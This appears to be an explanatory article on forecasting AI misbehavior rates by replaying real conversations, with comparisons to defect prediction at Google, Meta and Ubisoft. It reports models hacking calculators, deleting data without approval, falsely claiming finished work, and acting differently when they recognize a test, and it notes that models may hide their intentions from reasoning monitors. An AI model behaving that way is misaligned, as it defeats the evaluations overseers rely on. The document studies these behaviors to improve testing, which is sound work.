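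Williams and colleagues registered only some of their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. The first set, registered on March 6, 2026, did not significantly beat either baseline. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the baselines, one in the estimates from challenging prompts and the other a typing error that gave one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these made both baselines stronger. The simulation's remaining advantage over the challenging prompts was only just significant (p = 0.047), and they do not count it as confirmed.

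### Changed inputs and an unfaithful environment

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the predicted rate. An error like this can occur because users send the new model different inputs from those in the replay, or because the replay's setup differs from the real product's.

Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra replay. Let A be the forecast, which is GPT-5.4's rate when it answers GPT-5.2's recorded inputs. Let B be its rate when it answers its own recorded inputs in the same replay environment, and C its rate in real use. Then

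A / C = (A / B) × (B / C).

The first factor measures the effect of changed inputs, because only the inputs differ between A and B. The second measures the effect of the environment. These errors can cancel out. If changed inputs double the estimate and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

The largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users. They have since corrected this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to the difference because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

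This is fairly good news, since developers can improve a test environment but can't control what users send. However, B is available only after the release, when the new model has inputs of its own. Before the release, a developer can replay the current model on its own inputs, compare the result with its real rates, and correct the new model's forecasts by the ratio of real to replayed rates. Over the nine content categories that OpenAI also tests with challenging prompts, this correction would have made about as many forecasts worse as better. It would have helped for harassment, raising the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4.

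Changes in the inputs still matter. Within a single release, rates often varied more from week to week than between consecutive releases, although the largest changes came between releases. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled inputs from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Replaying agents that use tools

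Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites those calls depend on may have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on:

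- the original recording, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including temporary failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested how realistic the results were by comparing a real and a simulated ending of the same task and picking the one it judged to be real. Without these resources, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's errors. The misbehavior rates are better evidence. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, its rates roughly matched those in the recordings, within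 the margin of error.

The original recording helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one. The replay may therefore be least realistic for new behavior, which is what the developer most needs to find.

Other companies use similar methods for more modest purposes. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents with synthetic tool responses before customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setup. According to the paper, the simulation is valuable for guiding development decisions rather than for reproducing real use exactly, and Nubank still relies on live results when deciding what to deploy.

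### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't see a company's private conversations. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public data set collected in 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Although these inputs were years old, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior, compared with 50% for guessing. So an auditor could learn roughly which behaviors are common, but would often be wrong about which model is safer.

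OpenAI's graders use a model's private reasoning to detect deception, but auditors usually can't read that reasoning. Without it, the average error on the misaligned behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat comes from users of OpenAI's own models, so it may be less representative of how people use other companies' models. It also can't replace recordings of agents at work.

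### Rare and new failures

A replay can find only failures that happen in the sample. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 90% chance of showing no case. Rare-event methods such as importance sampling could help, but only if the recorded inputs can trigger the failure. If a new version can control a user's computer and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain no requests to do that.

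The evidence that this method can predict new kinds of misbehavior is encouraging but limited. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But this is only one example, identified in hindsight, and the behavior was fairly common.

A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. To calculate what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search detects any new behavior that appears at least 10 times. A behavior with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average in that many conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is only about 0.5%. If there were up to ten new behaviors at or above that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The calculation is sound, but it depends on the assumption about what the search detects.

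### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but few have been tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. It forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the replay pipeline had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only release for which OpenAI had committed to its ChatGPT forecasts without seeing the outcomes and then checked them.

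The change also makes the cards hard to compare. The forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was 8.6 per 100,000. The same card forecasts about as much forbidden content overall as with GPT-5.5, so much of the apparent drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from changes in measurement.

The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare two replays, which is the safer comparison. For Sol, OpenAI predicted 40% more forbidden sexual content than for GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. Its test for such changes would wrongly flag about one in ten unchanged categories, and OpenAI did not adjust for testing many categories. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own inputs, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The replay of Sol showed no calculator hacking. Because this behavior was missed earlier,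 the result is reassuring only if the new pipeline can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

For coding agents, replaying OpenAI's internal work with simulated tools predicted that Sol would more often do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This is a useful success for the method, although the card gives no exact figures for the comparison.

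OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of replay for the next model. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Flags for credential searches became more common even as the total fell. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings, which came from a mix of models.

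### From category rates to single inputs

Even an accurate category rate leaves open whether a few inputs carry most of the risk or all inputs share it. Suppose a replay of 100,000 inputs produces 50 flagged replies, and the released model then misbehaves at exactly that rate:

| | A few risky inputs | Risk spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| True risks | 50% for 100 inputs, zero for the rest | 0.05% for every input |
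| Flagged in the replay | 50 | 50 |
| Expected to be flagged again if those 50 are replayed once more | 25 | 0.025 |

The category forecast is perfect in both cases, but only in the first are the flagged inputs riskier than the average input.

A developer can find out which case applies by replaying each flagged input another 100 times. This takes 5,000 replies, a twentieth as many as the original run. About 2,500 of them would show misbehavior in the first case, and two or three in the second. The new estimates should exclude the original flagged replies, because the developer chose these inputs for producing them.

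Errors can also cancel out within a category. Suppose the replay finds 40 cases in coding conversations and 10 in web searches, but real use has 10 in coding and 40 in web searches. The total is right, but a tester who followed the replay would focus on coding when most cases occur in web searches. Williams and colleagues publish only category totals, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

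Replayed conversations can still supply labels for training or checking a per-input forecaster, but an unfaithful replay makes positive examples even scarcer. The replay predicted a rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 that would yield only three or four positive examples from 200,000 inputs, compared with about 70 at the real rate.

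## Using forecasts to direct testing and release decisions

Whether a forecast is good enough depends on what the developer does with it. Reading one more conversation costs a few dollars, while releasing a dangerous model can harm many people, so a forecast too weak to justify a release may still be a good way to decide what to test.

### When it pays to act

A developer should act on an input when

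risk × harm avoided > cost of acting.

Suppose a review costs $5 and catching a case of misbehavior avoids $500 of harm. Reviewing an input is then worthwhile if its risk of misbehavior is above 1%. If reviewers notice only half of the cases, the expected harm avoided per case falls to $250 and the threshold rises to 2%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. With the 1% threshold, a forecaster that overstates every risk tenfold would send reviewers to inputs with a true risk as low as 0.1%, where they would spend $5 to avoid 50 cents of expected harm.

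In the million-input example, which uses GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, the forecaster flags 10,313 inputs. Reviewing all of them finds 317 cases, or one in 33, compared with one in 2,841 for inputs chosen at random. At $5 a review, each case costs about $163 to find with the forecaster and $14,205 without it. The other 35 cases are among the 989,687 unflagged inputs, and finding them by reviewing all of those inputs would cost about $141,000 per case.

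The best policy therefore depends on how much harm a missed case does. The table adds the cost of reviews to the harm from missed cases, assuming that reviewers catch every case they read.

| Policy | Total cost at $50 of harm per case | At $5,000 | At $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $17,600 | $1,760,000 | $176,000,000 |
| Review flagged inputs | $53,315 | $226,565 | $17,551,565 |
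| Review everything | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The forecast saves money only in the middle column. In the left column, the harm is too small to justify any reviews, and in the right column, the harm is large enough that the developer should review the unflagged inputs too.

The average risk across all flagged inputs can also hide wasteful reviews. If the riskier half of these inputs contains 300 of the 317 cases, the other half has a risk of only 0.33%. At $500 of harm per case, reviewing the whole group still saves money, but reviewing only the riskier half would save more.

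These figures make a good case for extra testing, but they don't show that the model is safe. If each day a product receives 100 million such inputs, the unflagged ones will produce about 3,500 cases of misbehavior a day, even if the developer prevents every flagged case. The 90% recall behind that estimate may also not hold for a new version, and a small check would not reveal a drop. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged inputs has a 70% chance of containing no misbehavior.

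### What happened when programmers got risk scores

Google deployed a prediction algorithm across the company to warn programmers when they were changing code likely to contain bugs. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports no identifiable change in developers' behavior.

Poor predictions may not have been the main reason. Boyter (2015) quotes one of the study's authors, who recalls that the method behind the algorithm did pretty well at finding bad code when developers reviewed its output. The same author thinks bug prediction is more promising for automated uses, such as running the tests most likely to fail first.

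Later experience at Google suggests why warnings have so little effect. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that programmers ignore static analysis tools, which look for bugs without running the code, when a warning gives them nothing to do or when false alarms have made them distrust the tool. A warning that a whole file is risky can easily give them nothing to do. Tantithamthavorn and Hassan add that practitioners doubt the value of models that flag modules everyone already knows are bad. Similarly, a misbehavior forecaster that flags only obviously dangerous inputs, such as requests for bomb recipes, would not help an experienced tester.

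A quick forecast can be valuable simply because it determines where to run a slower check. *CLEVER* (Nayrolles and Hamou-Lhadj, 2018) describes a tool, designed by the game company Ubisoft, that checks each commit before the code leaves the programmer's computer. A quick model based on code metrics and edit history picks out suspicious commits. The tool then compares their code with past commits that introduced bugs, and if it finds a match, it shows the programmer how someone fixed the earlier bug. This takes 3.75 seconds on average, whereas comparing each commit with all known bugs would take about 25 minutes.

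On replayed commits from 12 game projects, the tool had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. An existing tool that used only metrics had 66% and 63%, so the second step mainly removed false alarms. Six Ubisoft employees judged 12 of the suggested fixes. The paper reports that two-thirds of these fixes (8) were each accepted by at least one employee, but the published answers show this for only 7. All six employees said they would use the tool. Ubisoft had not yet rolled the tool out, so the study can't show whether it prevented any bugs.

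### Meta's risk scores

Meta has published the most evidence from real use. It gives code changes a risk score, which estimates the probability that a change will cause a severe incident, meaning a fault that affects users. Engineers encounter the score mainly during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company restricts changes because outages would be especially damaging. If a change scores above the threshold, its author can wait until the freeze ends, reduce the risk, or ask a manager for an exception.

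In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), Abreu, Murali and colleagues used past changes to test how many incidents the score would have caught at three levels of strictness. They compared the logistic regression then in use with a language model they had fine-tuned on earlier changes and incidents.

| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the fine-tuned model |
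|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Both do much better than blocking changes at random, but neither can show that a change is safe. Even blocking half of all changes based on the regression would have let through 15% of the incidents. Without the fine-tuning, the language model caught fewer incidents than the regression at every level.

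*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) describes Meta's use of such scores during code freezes. Previously, experts listed the parts of the code they considered most important, and changes to those parts were restricted during a freeze. On past data, the experts' lists would have stopped 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% of incidents while stopping the same number of changes.

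During the winter 2023 freeze, the model stopped only 16% of changes, and over a third of those went ahead after the engineer gave a reason. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes went ahead and incidents fell by 52%.

Better selection probably explains only part of the drop between the two years. If the earlier freeze relied on the experts' lists, raising the share of incidents caught from 38% to 60.8% would have cut the remaining incidents by about 37%. That calculation assumes the same number of changes and the same share stopped, but the model stopped a smaller share and many more changes went in.

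Meta used the score to loosen a stricter rule, and every change still went through code review, automated tests and monitoring after release. An AI developer who skipped tests on inputs with low forecasts would take more risk, because that would remove safeguards of this kind. Meta (2025) lists 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and reviewers. It also reports that during one event in 2024, engineers made more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked. It says these had "minimal production impact" but gives no incident figures.

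The strongest evidence that a score can change behavior is a randomized trial from 2026. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 code changes, the riskiest 5% over five weeks. For about half of them, chosen at random, the system named an extra reviewer. Code authors who tried to proceed without approval from a recommended reviewer saw a warning, which they could bypass by giving a reason.

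Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%, while the time from publishing a change to completing it rose by only 0.45%. Meta's warning, unlike Google's, came with a specific person to ask and took a little effort to ignore, which may explain the different result. But the trial did not measure incidents, and Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that more comments and lower scores may not mean fewer failures.

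### Whether defect predictors save money

Even a predictor that finds bugs can cost more than it saves. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, compared 26 cross-project methods on 67 software products. One of the cost measures was

(false alarms + 15 × missed defects) / number of predictions.

The factor of 15 is the low end of published estimates, which put the cost of a missed defect at 15 to 50 times the cost of an extra check.

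Treating all code as defective did better on average than the predictors. On the two data collections, this rule cost 0.53 and 0.72 per module, compared with 2.92 and 1.49 for the Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu method, which had led the earlier benchmark. Only one method ranked significantly better than the rule, and only on one cost measure and one of the two collections. When only 20% of the code could be checked, no predictor did significantly better than starting with the smallest modules, which found about a third of the defects. The methods' ranking by cost was almost unrelated to their ranking by AUROC, MCC and two similar scores (correlation −0.05).

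The decision rule explains why checking everything did so well. If a miss costs 15 times as much as a false alarm, checking a module lowers the expected cost whenever its defect risk is above 1 in 16, or about 6%. In Herbold's two collections, 34% and 17% of modules were defective, so the average risk in each was well above that threshold.

For rare misbehavior, the same weighting of misses against false alarms gives the opposite answer. On the million inputs, the total loss would be 5,280 units from checking nothing, 10,521 from checking the flagged inputs and 999,648 from checking everything. Using the example forecaster gives the lowest loss only when a miss is between about 32 and 28,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer should therefore compare a forecaster with both checking nothing and checking everything, using a realistic estimate of the harm a miss would cause.

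Sharma and Sadam (2022), in *How Far Does the Predictive Decision Impact the Software Project?*, are more optimistic about cross-project prediction. They estimate that their method would save 50% to 69% of the testing budget, depending on the data collection. Herbold's objection still applies, because the estimate doesn't weight a missed defect 15 times as heavily as a false alarm. But they also report the false omission rate, the share of unflagged modules that turn out to be defective, which anyone who plans to leave unflagged inputs untested should know. In the million-input example, this rate is 35 in 989,687, or 0.0035%.

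### Four uses before a release

No AI developer appears to have published a record of how per-input forecasts affected a release decision. The order below, from least to most accuracy needed, is therefore based on the arithmetic and the experience with software.

| Use | Errors the developer can tolerate | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing inputs for more sampling | Many false alarms and many misses | The forecaster finds more misbehavior than simple rules do with the same number of samples |
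| Choosing cases for human review | False alarms, as long as each review is worth its cost; misses, if other tests cover them | Precision at the real base rate, for as many cases as reviewers can read |
| Restricting a tool or topic | Few false alarms, because users pay for them | Calibrated risks for the new version, labels checked by people, and a trial of the restriction |
| Approving a release | Very few misses, including new kinds of failure | A low upper limit on misbehavior among unflagged inputs, and accurate forecasts for several earlier releases |

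Forecasts need the least accuracy when developers use them to choose which inputs to sample more, because the extra samples correct the forecasts' mistakes. If a developer draws 100 more answers to an input with a high forecast and all are harmless, the only loss is some compute. The forecasts don't have to be calibrated, since only the order in which they rank inputs matters. Small improvements, like those Jones and colleagues found in allocating red-teaming budgets, are useful for this purpose.

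Human review costs more and depends on reviewers staying alert. Someone who reads 100 flagged conversations a day would need 103 days to get through the example's 10,313 and would find about three cases of misbehavior a day. With so few to find, reviewers may stop reading carefully, just as Google's programmers stopped trusting tools with too many false alarms. A developer can test for this by secretly adding known cases to the flagged conversations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

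With a restriction, the cost of a false alarm falls on users. Suppose the developer turns off the web browser for every flagged input. Of the 10,313 users affected, 9,996 would have had no problem. If p is the risk, the restriction pays when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × value of a harmless use.

At the flagged inputs' average risk of 3.07%, the harm has to be at least 32 times the value of a harmless use to justify restricting them. That is doubtful for calculator hacking but easily true for help with a violent crime. A temporary restriction with a way to request an exception, like Meta's freezes, makes mistakes less harmful, so the forecasts can be less accurate.

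Approving a release is different because it depends on all the inputs, and the forecaster leaves nearly all of them unflagged. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged inputs lead to misbehavior, a developer would need to test about 300,000 of them at random and find no misbehavior, using a grader that misses nothing. Those tests measure the risk directly, so the forecast adds little. Forecasts are more useful for stopping a release, because repeated sampling can confirm that a flagged input is dangerous however unreliable the forecaster is.

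### Cheap forecasts and neglected inputs

A poor forecast can still be worth having if it costs almost nothing. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* tested predictions for individual code changes in 11 software projects. With 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change, reviewers using the predictions would find 35% of the changes that introduced defects, only 1.75 times as many as they would find by inspecting changes at random. A misbehavior forecaster that did no better would still cut the cost of finding a case in the running example from $14,205 to about $8,100, and scoring an input's text costs a tiny fraction of a $5 review.

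Forecasts could draw attention away from unflagged inputs. At Meta, about three-quarters of severe incidents came from changes outside the riskiest 5%, even when the fine-tuned model ranked the changes. The reviewer trial measured only changes within that 5%. If the extra reviewers spent less time on other changes, those changes could have caused more incidents without affecting the trial's results.

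If reviewers of an AI model read only the inputs that a forecaster flags, they won't see the misbehavior it missed, so its recall will appear to be 100%. A forecaster retrained on those reviews learns nothing about the inputs it overlooked, so a new kind of misbehavior could remain unflagged through several versions.

Checking some unflagged inputs at random, as after a model update, guards against this. If reviewers in the example use a tenth of their 10,313 reviews for these checks, they will find about 285 of the known kind of case instead of 317. But their 1,031 random reviews will have a 95% chance of revealing any new problem that affects at least about one in 340 unflagged inputs. For rarer problems, an automated grader would have to screen a much larger random sample first.

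## How forecasts can be gamed

When a forecast decides how much testing a model gets, or whether it is released, people have a reason to influence the result. The developer can change how it measures the forecast's accuracy, and users can reword requests to get a lower risk score. The model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. All of this can happen without bad faith. For example, a developer who honestly tries several grading methods and keeps the one that looks most sensible can end up with the same inflated result as a developer who cheats.

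### Choices that the developer controls

A single choice can change which forecasting method looks better. In Williams and colleagues' main test, the replay did slightly worse than the old rates. Their tables show that it would have done better if they had left out one of the 20 categories, the category for presenting untrue statements as true. They had fixed the list of categories in advance and kept to it.

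The choice of cutoff also matters. Williams and colleagues emphasize changes by a factor of at least 1.5 when they score predictions of whether forbidden content will become more or less common, but their figures also allow other cutoffs.

| Changes counted | Number of changes | Replay correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 or more | 8 | 100% | 63% |
| Factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 92% | 54% |
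| All | 27 | 74% | 59% |

The replay leads in every row, but its lead is 38 percentage points in the second row and only 15 in the third. A cutoff of 1.5 is reasonable because small changes are partly noise, but none of the registered tests used it. A developer who wanted a flattering figure could try several cutoffs and publish the best result.

A developer can also game a forecast by choosing the comparison period afterwards. Misbehavior rates often vary more from week to week than between releases, so the developer has a good chance of finding a period that matches the forecast. Switching to a more lenient grader after the release would also make a forecast that was too low look accurate.

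Training on the scored inputs changes the model as well as the score. If a developer teaches a model to refuse 1,000 test requests, the risk from those requests falls, but the risk from similar requests outside the test may not. The result could resemble the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate on challenging prompts about nonviolent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI trained on these prompts, and there are innocent explanations, such as general safety training that worked best on flagrant requests. But an outsider who saw only the scores could not tell whether a developer had trained on the test prompts.

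### Users who adapt to the score

In strategic classification, people who know a decision rule change what the rule measures to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each input, and Contestant can then alter the input in exchange for a deduction from its score. Contestant scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it gains from any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance if the deduction is less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original input.

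The paper's example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, because this number correlates with success at school. Suppose admission is worth 2 to a family, each extra book costs 0.04, and the school requires 100 books. A family with 51 books can get in by buying 49 more for 1.96. If the school expects this, it can require 149 books instead. A family with 100 books still gains by buying another 49, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2 and gain nothing overall. The school then admits only the families that started with at least 100 books, although some of them have to buy up to 49 useless books.

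This remedy works poorly for a misbehavior forecast. Most users with harmless requests don't know the rule and won't adapt to it, so a stricter threshold would flag more of them. A determined user may also be able to reword a request with almost no effort. In Hardt and colleagues' model, if Contestant can turn any input into an accepted one for less than 2, every Contestant gets accepted, whatever the threshold.

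A forecaster is more robust if it relies on features that a user can't change without defeating the purpose of the request. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some parts of a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the message's purpose. A classifier that accounted for how much spammers would lose by making each change beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. The spam was real, but the researchers had to assume the size of these losses. They also proved that finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable when the losses have no simple structure.

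Rewording an input can lower its score either by fooling the forecaster or by reducing the real risk. Paraphrases can change a model's real risk by orders of magnitude, and the model may refuse the new wording, in which case the lower forecast is correct. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies cases like this, in which the same action can change both the measured features and the true outcome. A developer can distinguish gaming from a real reduction by sampling many answers to both versions. If the score fell but the measured risk didn't, the new wording fooled the forecaster.

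Someone seeking a harmful answer has to find wording that both gets a low risk score and makes the model comply, which is harder than doing either alone. But this may offer little protection, because in Karne's tests safety classifiers already caught a smaller share of the harmful requests that a model answered, before anyone had tried to fool them.

There is little evidence that programmers game defect scores or other software metrics, even though they have worked with metrics for decades and some are easy to game. If a rule flags the largest files, for example, a programmer can split a 1,000-line file into ten 100-line files without fixing a single bug. At Google, defect scores led to no identifiable change in programmers' behavior. In Meta's reviewer trial, more code changes ended below the high-risk threshold, but without data on incidents, nobody can tell whether the code became safer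 or only scored better.

A company could use records it already has to check whether programmers are lowering the risk scores of their code changes without lowering the risk. It would compare the incident rate for changes that started above the threshold and ended just below it with the rate for changes that scored just below it from the start. A higher rate in the first group would suggest that some programmers had done this.

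### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also change the outcome when nobody is trying to fool it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank considers an applicant likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification, in which people adapt their inputs to the rule in use, is a special case.

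Let θ stand for a forecaster's settings, D(θ) for the inputs and outcomes that result once people act on its forecasts, and ℓ for the loss on one case z. The performative risk is the average loss on those outcomes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary training assumes that D stays the same whatever the forecaster predicts. If D changes with the forecasts, developers usually retrain on the new outcomes, which changes the forecasts and therefore the outcomes again. A forecaster is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes its forecasts produce would not change it.

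Forecasts of misbehavior will often be self-defeating, because a high forecast prompts the developer to add safeguards. Suppose a kind of input has a risk of 2% without safeguards, and the developer responds to forecasts in such a way that

actual risk = 2% − 0.5 × forecast.

Suppose a forecast of 2% leads the developer to take precautions that lower the actual risk to 1%. A forecaster retrained on that result predicts 1%, the developer relaxes the precautions, and the risk rises to 1.5%. With further retraining, the risk goes to 1.25%, then 1.375%, and eventually settles at about 1.33%, where forecast and outcome agree. If the developer responded twice as strongly, the forecast would alternate between 2% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes don't react too strongly to the forecasts.

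The stable forecast of 1.33% does not get the best score, though. Its expected Brier loss is 0.0132, while a forecast of 4% would trigger enough safeguards to remove the misbehavior altogether, for a loss of 0.0016. The Brier score is guaranteed to reward an honest forecast only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Here a forecaster judged only by its score would do best to state three times the stable risk. Users would be safer, but they would also face more restrictions than the developer would choose with an accurate forecast.

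Some economists once thought this problem made forecasting people's behavior hopeless. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes how Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, argued that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. Other scholars replied that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, as the 1.33% forecast in the example does, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

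When a high forecast is followed by little misbehavior, a developer can't easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or the new safeguards worked. Replaying the same inputs through the model without those safeguards would show which, without exposing anyone to the answers.

### Models that recognize a test

To find out how easily a model can recognize a test, Williams and colleagues collected records of GPT-5.2 in traditional evaluations, real conversations and replayed conversations. They measured recognition in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and classified it as real use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test for misaligned behavior such as deception. A second monitor searched for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

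| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classified the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning showed metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

For replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. This is an important advantage of replays, but it may not hold for every product. When OpenAI later replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, signs of test awareness were much more common than in the original recordings, although some of those recordings came from other models.

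The detector's near-perfect score does not prove that GPT-5.2 behaves differently in tests. The detector was given an explicit question and the whole record, while the model doing the task was given neither. One of the evaluations was also a mathematics competition, and recognizing a competition problem is no reason for a model to solve it differently. Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

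Test prompts are usually harder or more provocative than ordinary messages, so misbehavior rates in tests and in real use would differ even if the model never noticed a test. Comparing those rates therefore would not show whether the model behaves differently when it does notice one. A better experiment would change only the cues that suggest a test. The developer would write two versions of the same task, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like real work, and sample many answers to each.

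Some evidence suggests that awareness affects behavior. Williams and colleagues had monitors judge how much awareness had influenced the model's decisions, and the monitors found an influence more often in alignment tests than in replays. This evidence depends on one language model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated an effect on behavior. Neither result gives the size of the effect for a particular input.

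A large effect could badly distort a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it classifies as real use and on 0.1% of those it classifies as tests, and that it recognizes tests as well as the detector does.

| Setting | Share taken for tests | Measured misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional evaluation | 99% | 0.11% |
| Replay, at 2.6 times the real share | 14% | 0.87% |
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.95% |

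The traditional evaluation understates the real rate by a factor of almost nine, while the replay understates it by less than a tenth. A developer therefore only needs the model to suspect it is being tested about as often during the test as in real use, rather than never.

### Which defense answers which threat

| Threat | Defense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks categories, cutoffs or time windows after seeing the results | Preregistered forecasts | Outsiders can't verify that nobody looked at the results early |
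| The developer changes the grader | Frozen graders | The grader's mistakes stay as well |
| The developer trains on the scored inputs | Secret test inputs | Each use reveals something about them |
| Users adapt, or the model behaves better in tests | Checks after release | Users have already met the failures |
| The developer controls the evidence | Outside assessors | The developer may limit their access and what they publish |

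A developer preregisters a forecast by depositing it in a public archive, together with the rules for judging it, before seeing the outcome. Williams and colleagues fixed their categories, scoring rule, statistical tests and comparison period this way. The comparison period ran from the 7th to the 21st day after GPT-5.4's release. They revised the forecasts on April 20, 2026, without changing any of these rules, and first looked at the outcomes the next day.

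Their record shows why the full history matters. The table gives the p-value for each version of the two main comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the replay if the replay were no better than the alternative.

| Version | Replay against old rates | Replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
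| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

A reader who saw only the middle row would think the replay had clearly beaten the challenging prompts. Each revision had a good reason, but one of the errors had favored the replay, and researchers are less likely to look for errors in results they like. Registration made the effect of these errors visible, because the scoring rules stayed the same, but it did not prevent them. It also does not ensure that a developer completes a check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecasts, for example, have not been tested.

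Freezing the grader prevents a change in the grading standard from being mistaken for a change in the model. OpenAI's graders for the challenging prompts changed after it published the original GPT-5 results, so Williams and colleagues had to recalculate those results before comparing them with later models. The freeze should cover both the grader's underlying language model and its written instructions, because updating either can change the labels. Even a frozen grader may miss more misbehavior in a new model. OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, which would lower the measured rate of deception without making the model more honest.

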